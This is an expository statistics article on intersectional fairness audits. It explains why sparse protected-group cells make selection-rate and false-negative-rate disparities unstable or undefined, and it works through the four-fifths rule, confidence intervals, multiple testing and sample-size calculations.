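# Intersectional fairness estimates with sparse protected-group cells: why they fail and what data they need

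## Protected-group cells and how quickly they empty

A fairness audit compares how a decision system, such as a hiring test or a model that refers patients for care, treats different groups of people. The auditor sorts the people in a set of recorded decisions by characteristics such as race, sex and age, and computes the same rate for every group. An intersectional audit sorts by several characteristics at once, so it compares Black women with white men, for instance, as well as women with men. The groups shrink quickly as characteristics are added. A dataset with thousands of women may contain only a handful of Hispanic women over 80, and a rate computed from so few people can be badly wrong or impossible to compute.

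A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which the law restricts discrimination or an auditor has reason to look for it. A *cell* is the set of people in a dataset who share the same combination of protected-attribute values. If an audit uses race, sex and age band, each person belongs to exactly one cell. A *sparse cell* has too few people, or too few with the relevant outcome, for a useful estimate. No fixed cell size defines sparsity, because 200 people can be more than enough for a common outcome but too few for a rare one.

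Audits look at combinations of attributes because a group can suffer a harm that does not appear in comparisons by either attribute alone. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) described a suit by five Black women over seniority-based layoffs at General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 had lost their jobs, but the court refused to let the five sue on behalf of Black women specifically. In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) point out that a machine learning system can likewise look fair by race and fair by sex and still treat one combination of the two much worse.

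### Rates, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Two rates matter most in what follows. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who truly belong to the positive class whom the system rejects or misses. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, illustrate both with a hypothetical hospital that scores diabetes patients and refers everyone above a threshold to a programme of extra care after discharge. The selection rate of a cell is the share of its patients whom the hospital refers. For the false negative rate they take readmission within 30 days as the sign that a patient needed the programme:

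false negative rate = readmitted patients not referred ÷ all readmitted patients

The denominator of a selection rate is everyone in the cell, while the denominator of a false negative rate is only the patients who came back to hospital, usually a far smaller group. To calculate a false negative rate, the auditor also needs to know what happened to each patient afterwards.

A *disparity* is a difference or ratio between groups in one of these rates. Suppose an auditor has sorted an employer's applicants into cells. The employer selected 0 of the 6 applicants in a small cell and 60 of the 200 in a large one, so the selection rates are 0% and 30%. The disparity is 30 percentage points as a difference and 0 ÷ 0.30 = 0 as a ratio.

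In employment law, that ratio is called the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, federal enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

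Because the test is a ratio, two pairs of selection rates with the same four-percentage-point gap can get opposite results. Rates of 10% and 14% give an impact ratio of 0.71, which fails, while rates of 86% and 90% give 0.96, which passes.

In the hiring example, suppose the large cell has the highest selection rate. The passing threshold is then four-fifths of 30%, or 24%. A cell of six people cannot have a rate close to that. One selected applicant gives a rate of 17% and an impact ratio of 0.56, while two give a rate of 33%, which is higher than the large cell's. Two hiring decisions can therefore move the small cell from an impact ratio of zero to a pass, whereas in the large cell they change the selection rate by one percentage point.

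The guidelines partly address this difficulty. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. For the invented employer, that could mean adding applicants from earlier years to the six. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

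The rule covers "any race, sex, or ethnic group", with no mention of combinations of them. Researchers have since extended it to cells. Gohar and Cheng describe one such extension, differential fairness, which compares every pair of cells by the ratio of their outcome probabilities and replaces the fixed 0.8 cut-off with a sliding scale.

The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June that they are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for disparate effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, though it noted that they were still in effect. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations on July 31. National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission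 in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if rescission changes employers' legal risks, the ratio will be calculated the same way and small cells will still cause problems for it.

### How the number of cells grows

The number of possible cells is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. With n two-valued attributes, there are 2^n cells, so three attributes give 8 cells and ten give 1,024. Real attributes often have more than two values, which makes the number of cells grow faster.

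Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, work through a European case. They assume three attributes with two values (such as whether a person is non-white), one with three (gender as male, female or neither), nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. The count is

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 cells.

Auditing the same attributes one at a time would compare only 30 groups, because the numbers of values are added instead of multiplied. Himmelreich and colleagues think 2,592 groups may be a conservative count. Europe has more than nine discernible ethnic groups and more than twelve nationalities, and the list of attributes leaves out age, which the law protects. Adding five age bands would bring the total to 12,960.

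A sample of 5,000 people spread evenly over 2,592 cells would put about two in each. Averaging 100 per cell would take 259,200 people. Samples of that size are rare in auditing because, according to Himmelreich and colleagues, judging whether a prediction was correct requires establishing each person's true outcome, which is usually costly. The invented employer could count its selected applicants from its own files, but to compute a false negative rate it would also have to find out which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

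The combinations with some history of discrimination are often small, so an audit that sensibly estimates only those, rather than all 2,592, can still run short of people. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma in the housing market and Maghrebi French in the labour market, which are minorities within single nationalities even before they are divided by sex or age. Shortages can also occur in audits that have far fewer than thousands of cells.

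### Counts from two datasets

The UCI Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers use to test income predictions, has 48,842 records. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted the people in its cells as they added protected attributes one at a time.

| Protected attributes | Smallest cell | Median cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9,216 | 14,719 |
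| Gender, nationality | 963 | 5,195 |
| Gender, nationality, race | 5 | 172 |

The growing number of cells accounts for only a small part of this fall. Gender has two values here, so the median cell size is the average of the two, and together they must hold about 29,400 people (the counts apparently cover only part of the dataset). Race has five values in the original data, so combining it with two genders and two nationality codes gives at most 20 cells. An even split would put nearly 1,500 people in each, but half of the actual cells have about 172 or fewer, and the smallest has 5. The number of cells grew at most tenfold, while the size of the smallest cell shrank by a factor of more than 1,800.

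The rest of the fall comes from unequal group sizes. Most people in the dataset have US nationality, so the "other" nationality group is small, and its overlap with a small racial group is smaller still. If one trait occurs in 10% of a population and another in 1%, and the two are unrelated, only one person in a thousand has both, or about five people in a sample of 5,000. If the traits are related, the number can be higher or lower, but a cell formed from several minorities generally empties much sooner than the average cell.

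These counts also depend on very coarse categories. Nationality has only two values, "US" and "other", and listing actual countries would have produced much smaller cells. For their own experiments, Foulds and colleagues made the race categories coarser by merging Native Americans into "other", because both groups had very few people.

Herlihy and colleagues test a regression method on the second dataset, which consists of hospital records of diabetes patients. Their evaluation sample has 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are female. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and 6 of those are Hispanic. The first two groups are large enough to draw some conclusions about, but restricting the sample to Hispanic patients removes 99% of the women over 80.

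Gender, age band and race or ethnicity divide this sample into 32 cells, with an average of 156 patients each. A few large cells hold most of the patients, while 8 cells have fewer than 10 and nearly half have fewer than 25. An auditor who planned a study from the total sample size or the average per cell would therefore expect usable estimates for many groups that have almost no patients.

### Three kinds of empty cell

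Some cells are empty because, by chance, the sample included no one with that combination of traits, although such people exist in the population. If Hispanic women over 80 make up 6 in every 5,000 diabetes patients, a random sample of 500 patients would contain none of them about 55% of the time. Collecting more data would eventually fill the cell. Until then, the data contain no direct information about how the system treats these women, so the lack of a measured disparity is not evidence that they fare well.

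Other cells are empty because the combination cannot occur. Statisticians call such a cell a structural zero. For example, the record-keeping categories in the federal guidelines define "Hispanic" as a group regardless of race, and "white" as whites other than Hispanic. If an auditor crosses a race column that follows these definitions with a separate yes-or-no column for Hispanic origin, the cell for people who are both Hispanic and "white other than Hispanic" will stay empty however many applicants the employer has. The auditor should remove this cell before starting the analysis, because filling it with artificial counts would produce a selection rate for a group that cannot exist.

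Software cannot distinguish an impossible combination from a group that the sample missed by chance using the counts alone, because both appear as a zero. Differential fairness, as Foulds and colleagues define it, compares all cells whose probability in the population is above zero, which excludes only impossible combinations. The simplest version, which an auditor computes directly from data, compares all cells with at least one person in the sample, so it also drops every group the sample missed, without warning. Someone who knows how the categories work has to go through the zeros and decide which are groups that exist in the population.

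A cell can also contain people but none of the cases needed to compute a particular metric. The false negative rate is calculated only over people who actually belong to the positive class, whether or not the system identified them. Herlihy and colleagues note that the estimate is undefined when a cell has no such people. If one diabetes patient in ten returned to hospital within 30 days, a cell of 6 would contain 0.6 readmitted patients on average, and many such cells would contain none, making their false negative rate 0 ÷ 0. The selection rate could still be computed for these cells, so an audit can report a group's selection rate but have no false negative rate to report.

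The small cell in the hiring example is not empty in any of these senses. It has six applicants, so 0 ÷ 6 gives a valid estimate of zero, though an unreliable one. But if none of the six were qualified for the job, the cell would have no false negative rate, because that rate is calculated only from qualified applicants. The audit then could not show how the employer treats qualified people from that group.

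Collecting more data helps with every problem except impossible combinations, but many auditors must work with the records they are given. Herlihy and colleagues observe that very small groups tend to drop out of the analysis or end up in a catch-all category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. The main remedies are merging cells into larger groups before estimating (*coarsening*), adding small artificial counts so that no estimated rate is exactly 0 or 1 (*smoothing*), using information from other cells to help estimate a small one (*partial pooling*), and leaving out or not reporting any cell below a *minimum count*.

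## Probability theory: why small cells give unstable or undefined disparities

The employer in the hiring example selected none of the six applicants in its small cell and 30% of the 200 in its large one. Chance alone could easily have produced this result. Suppose the employer selects each applicant in either cell with probability 0.3. It then rejects any one applicant with probability 0.7 and all six with probability 0.7^6, or about 12%. If an auditor examined 100 such employers, all treating the two groups alike, about 12 would be expected to have a selection rate of zero in the small cell.

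### Noise in a rate and in a difference

Call the true selection rate p. This is the share of people the employer would select from a cell over a very large number of applicants. Score each decision as 1 for a selection and 0 for a rejection. The average score is p, and its variance (the average squared distance from p) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the n decisions in a cell are independent, their variances add up, so the number of people selected has variance np(1 − p). The observed rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

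standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is 18.7 percentage points for a cell of six people and 3.2 points for a cell of 200. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the cell size, so an auditor needs four times as many people to halve it.

The variances of two independent rates also add up when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other:

standard error of a difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

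For the employer's two cells, this comes to 19.0 points, nearly all of it from the cell with six applicants. Increasing the large cell from 200 people to 20,000 would reduce it only to 18.7. A disparity is therefore about as noisy as the rate estimated from the smaller cell, however large the whole dataset is.

For a false negative rate, n is only the number of actual positives. In a cell of 100 diabetes patients, 10 of whom returned to hospital, the standard error is 4.6 points for the selection rate but 14.5 points for the false negative rate if both true rates are 30%. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), which applies its methods to a COVID-19 risk model, reports highly variable error-rate estimates for groups with fewer than ten false negatives.

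A confidence interval expresses this noise as a range of plausible true rates. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval contains every true rate p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the one observed and at least a 2.5% chance of one as high. When the employer selects nobody from a cell of six, the interval runs from 0 to 46%, where the upper end is the p that solves (1 − p)^6 = 0.025. The data are consistent with an employer that never hires from this group and with one that prefers it to the other group.

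### Zero counts and undefined ratios

Differences between rates are noisy in small cells, but an auditor can always compute them if both cells contain people. Ratios of rates can fail altogether. A ratio is 0 when only its numerator is zero, however few people are in the cells, infinite when only its denominator is zero, and undefined when both are zero.

Differential fairness can fail in the same way. Its epsilon is the largest absolute log ratio of outcome probabilities between any two cells, and Foulds and colleagues note that zero counts can make the estimate infinite or undefined. In the hiring example epsilon is infinite, but it would fall to 0.59 if the employer had selected one applicant from the small cell and to 0.11 if it had selected two. Epsilon covers every outcome, including rejection, so it would also be infinite if the employer had selected all six. In an audit with 30 cells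 of six people, each with a true selection rate of 30%, epsilon would be infinite or undefined about 98% of the time despite equal treatment, because at least one cell would have identical decisions for everyone.

Audit software follows different conventions in these cases. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for fairness assessment, shows "NaN" (not a number) for any combination of attributes that has no people in the dataset. Its ratio function divides the lowest group rate by the highest, so a single cell without selections makes the result exactly 0. The function's reference page gives no rule for when every group has a rate of zero.

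Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features* contains an example of the first problem. It treats the Adult census data as loan applications and compares race and sex groups within invented credit-score bands. In the highest band, the model selected none of the 54 Black women, none of the 21 women of "other" race and none of the 4 men of "other" race, so the ratio for the band is 0. The model selected 3.6% of the 470 people in this band overall. Even if that were the true rate in all six cells, at least one cell would have no selections more than 97% of the time. The larger cells offer better evidence of a disparity, since the model selected 14% of the 70 white men and 2% of the 306 white women.

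The same example also reports an F-score, an accuracy measure that is undefined when a cell has no actual positives and no predicted ones. A setting in the example replaces the undefined value with 1, so the cells of 21 and 4 people receive the maximum score even though they lack the information to calculate one.

AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, divides the selection rate of the "unprivileged" group by that of the "privileged" group. If the privileged group's rate is zero, it returns 0 with a warning by default, though the user can choose 1 instead. Both values can mislead. If an auditor labels the small cell in the hiring example as privileged, the quotient is 0.30 ÷ 0, which is infinite because the employer favoured the large cell. But a ratio of 0 would normally mean that the employer selected nobody from the large cell, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the two selection rates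 were equal. AIF360 applies the same rule to ratios of any other metric. Amazon's code for its SageMaker Clarify tool uses a division function that returns 0 for 0 ÷ 0 and infinity for a positive number divided by zero.

AIF360 offers a smoothed version of epsilon. When there are two outcomes, its default setting adds 0.5 to the count of each outcome in each cell, which changes epsilon in the hiring example from infinity to 1.44.

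An auditor who reads only the final ratio or epsilon will not notice any of these substitutions. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* strongly advises printing the number of people in every cell next to the metrics. These counts would reveal the cell of four, but to assess a false negative rate, the auditor also needs the number of actual positives in each cell.

### Intervals with no width

A confidence interval, which many auditors would add to guard against noise, may not show the uncertainty in a small cell. The common textbook formula, the *Wald interval*, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it uses the observed rate to estimate the standard error because the true rate is unknown. If the employer selects none of the six applicants, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/6) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, just as it would if the employer rejected 6,000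 out of 6,000.

| People selected | Wald 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 46% |
| 1 of 6 | −13% to 46% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 0 of 25 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 14% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

These failures happen often enough to push the Wald interval's coverage well below the nominal 95%. For a cell of six with a true rate of 30%, the interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time, and nearly all the misses come from samples with no selections. For a cell of 25 with a true rate of 5%, it contains the true rate only 72% of the time. The exact interval contains the true rate 99% of the time in the cell of six, so it is somewhat wider than necessary.

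The error is worse when an auditor uses the Wald formula to compare two cells. The small cell adds nothing to the estimated standard error, so the total is just the large cell's 3.2 points. The 30-point difference then appears to be more than nine standard errors from zero, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But an exact calculation shows that if 60 selections fell at random among the 206 applicants, the small cell would receive none of them about 12% of the time.

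*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the same collapse in models that penalise disparities during training, where a few tiny cells with rates near 0 or 1 can dominate the result. It replaces the Wald statistic with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares how well equal and unequal rates explain the counts and does not divide by an estimated variance. For the hiring example, this statistic is 4.2, compared with 86 for the squared Wald statistic. The usual cut-off for both is 3.84, so even the likelihood-ratio statistic narrowly passes it, although the exact calculation does not support a difference. The cut-off comes from large-sample theory, and six people are too few for that theory to hold.

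Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use the Wald test only when there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside the cell and outside it. Otherwise, they start by treating all selection rates as equally likely, then update on the data. With the large cell as the comparison group, this method gives a probability of about 8% that the small cell's true selection rate is higher than the large cell's. Their test reports a violation only if this probability is below 2.5%, so it would not report one here.

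Resampling does not solve the problem of zeros. Fairlearn computes *bootstrap* intervals by drawing many new datasets at random, with replacement, from the original one and recording how much the metric varies. Redrawing six rejected applicants can never produce a selected one, so the bootstrap interval for the small cell also has zero width. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* warns that the method assumes a representative sample and that this limitation is the most likely to cause trouble in practice.

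### Why the largest gap is too large

So far the auditor has compared two cells chosen in advance, but intersectional audits usually report the worst case, such as the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all cells. On average, this observed gap is larger than the true gap, because the cells with the most extreme observed rates are partly there by chance.

If 30 cells of 25 people each have a true selection rate of 30%, the standard error of each observed rate is √(0.21/25), or 9.2 percentage points. If the observed rates are independent and normally distributed, the highest and lowest of the 30 lie about 4.09 standard errors apart on average. The expected gap is therefore about 37 percentage points, typically between a highest rate of about 49% and a lowest of about 11%, although the true gap is zero.

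The number of cells matters as well as their size. If the auditor had divided the same 750 people into two groups of 375, the expected gap would have been 2.7 points, and with six groups of 125 it would have been about 10. An auditor who splits a dataset into more and smaller groups will therefore see the worst-case gap grow even if the employer treats everyone alike, and may wrongly conclude that the single-attribute comparisons missed a real disparity.

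Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects summary measures of disparity in general. They examined six, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance of the rates across groups. In simulations with 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. This makes it hard to compare attributes with different numbers of groups. A model can appear to discriminate more by language, with 40 groups, than by age, with 15, even when the true variation is the same.

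For the variance, the size of the error has a simple formula. If σ_k is the standard error of the rate in group k, then on average

observed variance = true variance + average of the σ_k².

The proposed correction estimates each σ_k² from the data, subtracts the average of these estimates from the observed variance, and replaces any negative result with zero. Statisticians have used the same correction since the 1950s, for example to measure how much results really differ between medical studies. In the 30-cell example, the expected observed variance of 0.0084 is all noise, and subtracting the average squared standard error brings it close to zero.

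The subtraction removes slightly too little noise because it uses the Wald formula, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed rate. A cell with no selections adds nothing to the correction, although its rate is still uncertain. On average, the formula gives 96% of the true sampling variance for cells of 25 people but only 83% for cells of six. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove this average shortfall.

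Computing an interval for the corrected variance is harder because a bootstrap sample contains noise from both the original sampling and the resampling, about twice as much as the correction assumes. Lum and colleagues therefore derived a "double-corrected" estimator that subtracts both sources of noise. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, running each scenario 1,000 times and counting how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

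| Group sizes and true performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups performed equally, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. The double-corrected intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time when performance differed, and more often than that when performance was equal. The smallest groups in this test had ten people, so it provides little evidence about cells of five or six.

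The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on the Adult dataset and measured its true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero variation for both attributes, but the double-corrected intervals included it, leaving open whether the classifier's true positive rate differs between groups.

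This method corrects only the variance, so it doesn't directly help an auditor who needs the largest gap or the lowest impact ratio. At the time, Fairlearn reported worst-case gaps with no measure of uncertainty. It has since added the bootstrap, but a bootstrap interval for the largest gap has the same problem of including sampling noise twice, once from the original data and again from the resampling. In the 30-cell example, the largest gap would average about 52 points across resamples, even further from the truth than the original 37.

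Later work has largely turned from correcting summary numbers to testing the cells themselves. Himmelreich and colleagues, including Lum, build fairness metrics out of hypothesis tests. They argue that Bayesian point estimates, even if more accurate, do not allow the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* instead scores each cell by its "significant excess", the distance between zero and the nearer end of the confidence interval for its disparity. A cell whose interval includes zero scores zero, so most of the 30 equal cells would add nothing to the total. However, a small cell with a real disparity will often score zero too.

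### Testing many cells at once

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where no disparity exists. If an auditor tests 30 cells that the employer treats equally, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Testing all 2,592 cells of the European example, with enough data to do so, would produce about 130 false alarms. Comparing every pair of cells, rather than testing each cell once, increases the number further. For 30 cells there are 435 pairs, which would produce about 22 false alarms on average.

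Testing only the most extreme pair does not avoid this problem. In the 30-cell example, the expected gap of 37 points is 2.9 times the standard error of a difference between two cells. An ordinary test would give it a p-value of about 0.004, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two cells picked beforehand. But the auditor picked the highest and lowest of 30 cells, and chance alone produces a gap of this size between those on average.

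The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 30 cells, each test must meet a level of 0.17% instead of 5%. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it makes real disparities harder to detect, and more so with each cell added to the audit. If the normal selection rate is 30% and the employer rejects everyone in a cell, a significant result requires 11 applicants when the auditor tests that cell alone and 20 with the correction for 30 cells.

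Some less strict methods limit the share of false alarms among the reported disparities instead of the chance of having any. Himmelreich and colleagues cite Cherian and Candès, who use a bootstrap procedure to compute bounds that hold for many subpopulations at once. These bounds remain valid when an auditor looks at all the cells and then reports the worst, but they cannot make the estimate for a cell of six precise.

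### False alarms and misses under the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule alone does not account for noise. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers with two-stage selection procedures. They drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations, so any ratio below 0.8 was a false alarm.

The binomial distribution gives the error rates for a single small cell. If the large cell's 30% is its true rate, the passing threshold is 24%. The table shows the chance that the small cell fails when its true rate is also 30%, and the chance that it passes when its true rate is only 15%, a true impact ratio of 0.5.

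| People in the small cell | Fails despite equal treatment | Passes despite half the selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42% | 22% |
| 25 | 19% | 16% |
| 100 | 8% | 1% |

The first column of errors understates the problem because it omits cases in which the large cell fails. The large cell fails whenever the employer selects three or more of the six in the small cell, because the small cell then becomes the benchmark. Both groups pass only when the employer selects exactly two of the six, which happens 32% of the time. The rule would therefore flag one group or the other in 68% of audits of an employer that treats them identically.

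With many cells, every cell is compared with the inflated maximum. In the example of 30 equal cells, the highest cell often has 12 selections out of 25, or 48%. The threshold is then 38%, which is above the cells' shared true rate, and about 24 of the 30 would fail.

An audit with few applicants in a group can miss a disparity even when the true selection rates are far apart. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026), which objects to the rule as a fairness metric for algorithms, illustrates the rule with selection rates of 67% for Black applicants and 90% for white applicants. The ratio is 0.74, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If those were the true rates and an audit compared only six Black applicants with a large white group, the tool would select at least five of the six 36% of the time and pass.

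A significance test, which the federal guidelines allow for, would prevent most of the false alarms in the smallest cells, but it could not detect the disparities that the rule misses there. Even the most extreme result, rejection of all six applicants, has a 12% probability under equal treatment, so no result from this cell could show on an exact test that its true selection rate is below 30%.

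## Sample-size calculations: how much data a reliable estimate needs

Six applicants are too few to show that an employer disfavours a group, even if it rejects all six. The number needed depends on what the auditor wants to establish. An auditor may want to estimate a single cell's rate to within a chosen margin, or to detect a gap between two cells. An auditor or an employer may also want to show that no important gap exists, which usually takes the most data. All three calculations require guesses about rates that nobody has measured yet, so *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) advises treating the results as rough approximations.

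### Estimating one cell's rate

The *margin of error* is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or about 1.96 standard errors. If the auditor wants a margin m around a rate p, then m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for the number of people gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m².

For a rate of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 97 people after rounding up. A margin of 5 points requires 385 people, because halving the margin quadruples the required sample. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so 97 is a safe choice for an auditor who doesn't know the rate in advance. At the hiring example's 30%, 81 people are enough.

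The formula gives misleadingly small sample sizes for rare outcomes. For a selection rate of 10%, a 10-point margin requires only 35 people, but the interval would then run from 0% (total exclusion) to 20% (twice the expected rate). Because the four-fifths rule compares rates by their ratio, a margin proportional to the rate makes more sense. To estimate a rate to within a fifth of its own value, an auditor needs 97 people if the rate is 50%, 865 if it is 10% and 4,706 if it is 2%.

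### Detecting a gap between two cells

An auditor who looks for a gap needs a test with enough *power*, which is the probability of a significant result when a gap of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a gap when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true one, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors too small. The test therefore reaches 80% power when the true gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With n people in each cell, the standard error of the difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n), so

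n per cell = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

All four pairs of selection rates in this table have an impact ratio of exactly 0.8.

| Selection rates | Gap in points | People needed per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 | 385 |
| 30% and 24% | 6 | 856 |
| 10% and 8% | 2 | 3,211 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 0.4 | 17,339 |

The four-fifths rule treats these cases alike, but an auditor needs 45 times as many people to detect the last gap as the first, so a fixed minimum cell size won't work for both an employer that accepts half its applicants and one that accepts one in fifty.

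If the comparison cell is very large, its rate adds almost no noise, and the small cell can be about half the size it would be if the two cells were equal. For rates of 50% and 40%, it needs roughly 190 people instead of 385. If the comparison cell is only moderately large, it can add too much noise for a larger small cell to overcome. In the hiring example, the large cell has 200 applicants, and its selection rate has a standard error of 3.2 points. Detecting a 6-point gap with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 2.1 points for the whole difference, which no number of extra applicants in the small cell can achieve. The large cell would need at least 458 applicants.

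A significant result shows that the rates differ, but not that the impact ratio is below 0.8. To show that a gap exceeds a tolerated level, Singh and colleagues subtract the tolerance from the expected gap and square the result in the sample-size formula. If the true selection rates are 50% and 30%, 91 people per cell are enough to show that the rates differ. Showing that they differ by more than 10 points takes 362 per cell, because only half the gap lies beyond the tolerance.

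Testing many cells increases the required sample size further. If the auditor compares 30 cells with a reference group and applies the Bonferroni correction, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.14, and detecting 50% against 40% requires 779 people per cell instead of 385.

The choice of metric can matter more than any of this. In an example, Singh and colleagues used a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000, with census survey data on Black and white respondents. To detect the gaps they had observed, an auditor would need 855 people in total for selection rates (a 9-point gap) and 1,379 for true positive rates (11 points). For negative predictive value, the share of people predicted to earn $50,000 or less who actually do, the gap was only 0.3 points, and detecting it would take 846,671 people. Few auditors would care about a gap that small, so it makes sense to decide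 beforehand which gaps matter instead of planning around whatever gap a pilot study finds.

### Showing that no important gap exists

A test that finds no significant gap does not show that the groups fare equally. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a stress test of fairness audits on synthetic clinical data, lists three explanations for such a result, which the audit's output cannot distinguish: there may be no disparity, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the audit to detect a disparity.

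An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, and the system passes only if the data rule this out. The auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that it lies entirely inside the tolerance on both sides. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this method for regulatory audits. Ordinary significance tests flag trivial gaps in large datasets, and a firm with little data can pass them because they have too little power to detect a real gap.

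With a tolerance of 10 points, selection rates near 50% and no true gap, an equivalence test needs 429 people per cell for an 80% chance of passing. That is only slightly more than the 385 needed to detect a 10-point gap, but the assumption of no true gap is generous. If the true rates are 50% and 45%, the gap is only 5 points below the limit, and the requirement rises to 1,231. A stricter tolerance also requires more data, and showing that the gap is below 5 points takes 1,713 people per cell even when the true gap is zero. Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a gap because auditors tend to tolerate only gaps smaller than the ones they set out to detect, and any real difference uses up part of the tolerance.

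Small cells cannot pass such a test. With fewer than about 136 people per cell and rates near 50%, the 90% interval extends beyond 10 points on each side even if the two observed rates are identical. A regulator who required equivalence for every intersectional cell would fail most employers whatever their conduct. Employers might respond by gathering more data, but they could also merge cells until none was too small. Allowing three possible results for sparse cells seems more honest: a gap, equivalence within the tolerance, or not enough data to tell. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* similarly advises auditors to call a subgroup "unresolved" if its disparity is not significant and to report the smallest gap that the data could have detected.

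### From a cell to a whole dataset

These numbers refer to people inside a cell. If the cell makes up 0.5% of the population, a random sample must contain about 97 ÷ 0.005 = 19,400 people to include 97 of them on average. Nearly half of such samples would include fewer than 97, and an auditor who wants to be 95% sure of reaching 97 would need a sample of about 22,800.

Estimating a cell's false negative rate requires 97 actual positives, not just 97 people. If 11% of the cell's members are positives, the dataset must have about 176,000 records (19,400 ÷ 0.11).

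Herlihy and colleagues' evaluation sample of 5,000 diabetes patients included only 6 Hispanic women over 80. The researchers drew the sample from 73,988 admissions to 130 US hospitals over ten years. At the same proportion, the full set would include about 89 admissions of Hispanic women over 80. If 11% of those admissions led to readmission, about 10 cases would be available for estimating the false negative rate.

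The same shortage appears in the hospital data used in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), even before ethnicity is combined with sex or age. The paper is about how much data is needed to develop a clinical prediction model that estimates each patient's risk precisely, but someone auditing a model would face the same subgroup counts. The dataset has 20,413 intensive-care patients, of whom 17% developed acute kidney injury. The third column below gives the approximate numbers in a random sample of 511, the minimum that existing guidelines would accept for developing the model.

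| Recorded ethnicity | In 20,413 patients | In 511 patients |
|---|---|---|
| White | 14,774 | 370 |
| Unknown | 2,237 | 56 |
| Black | 1,584 | 40 |
| Hispanic | 731 | 18 |
| Other | 579 | 14 |
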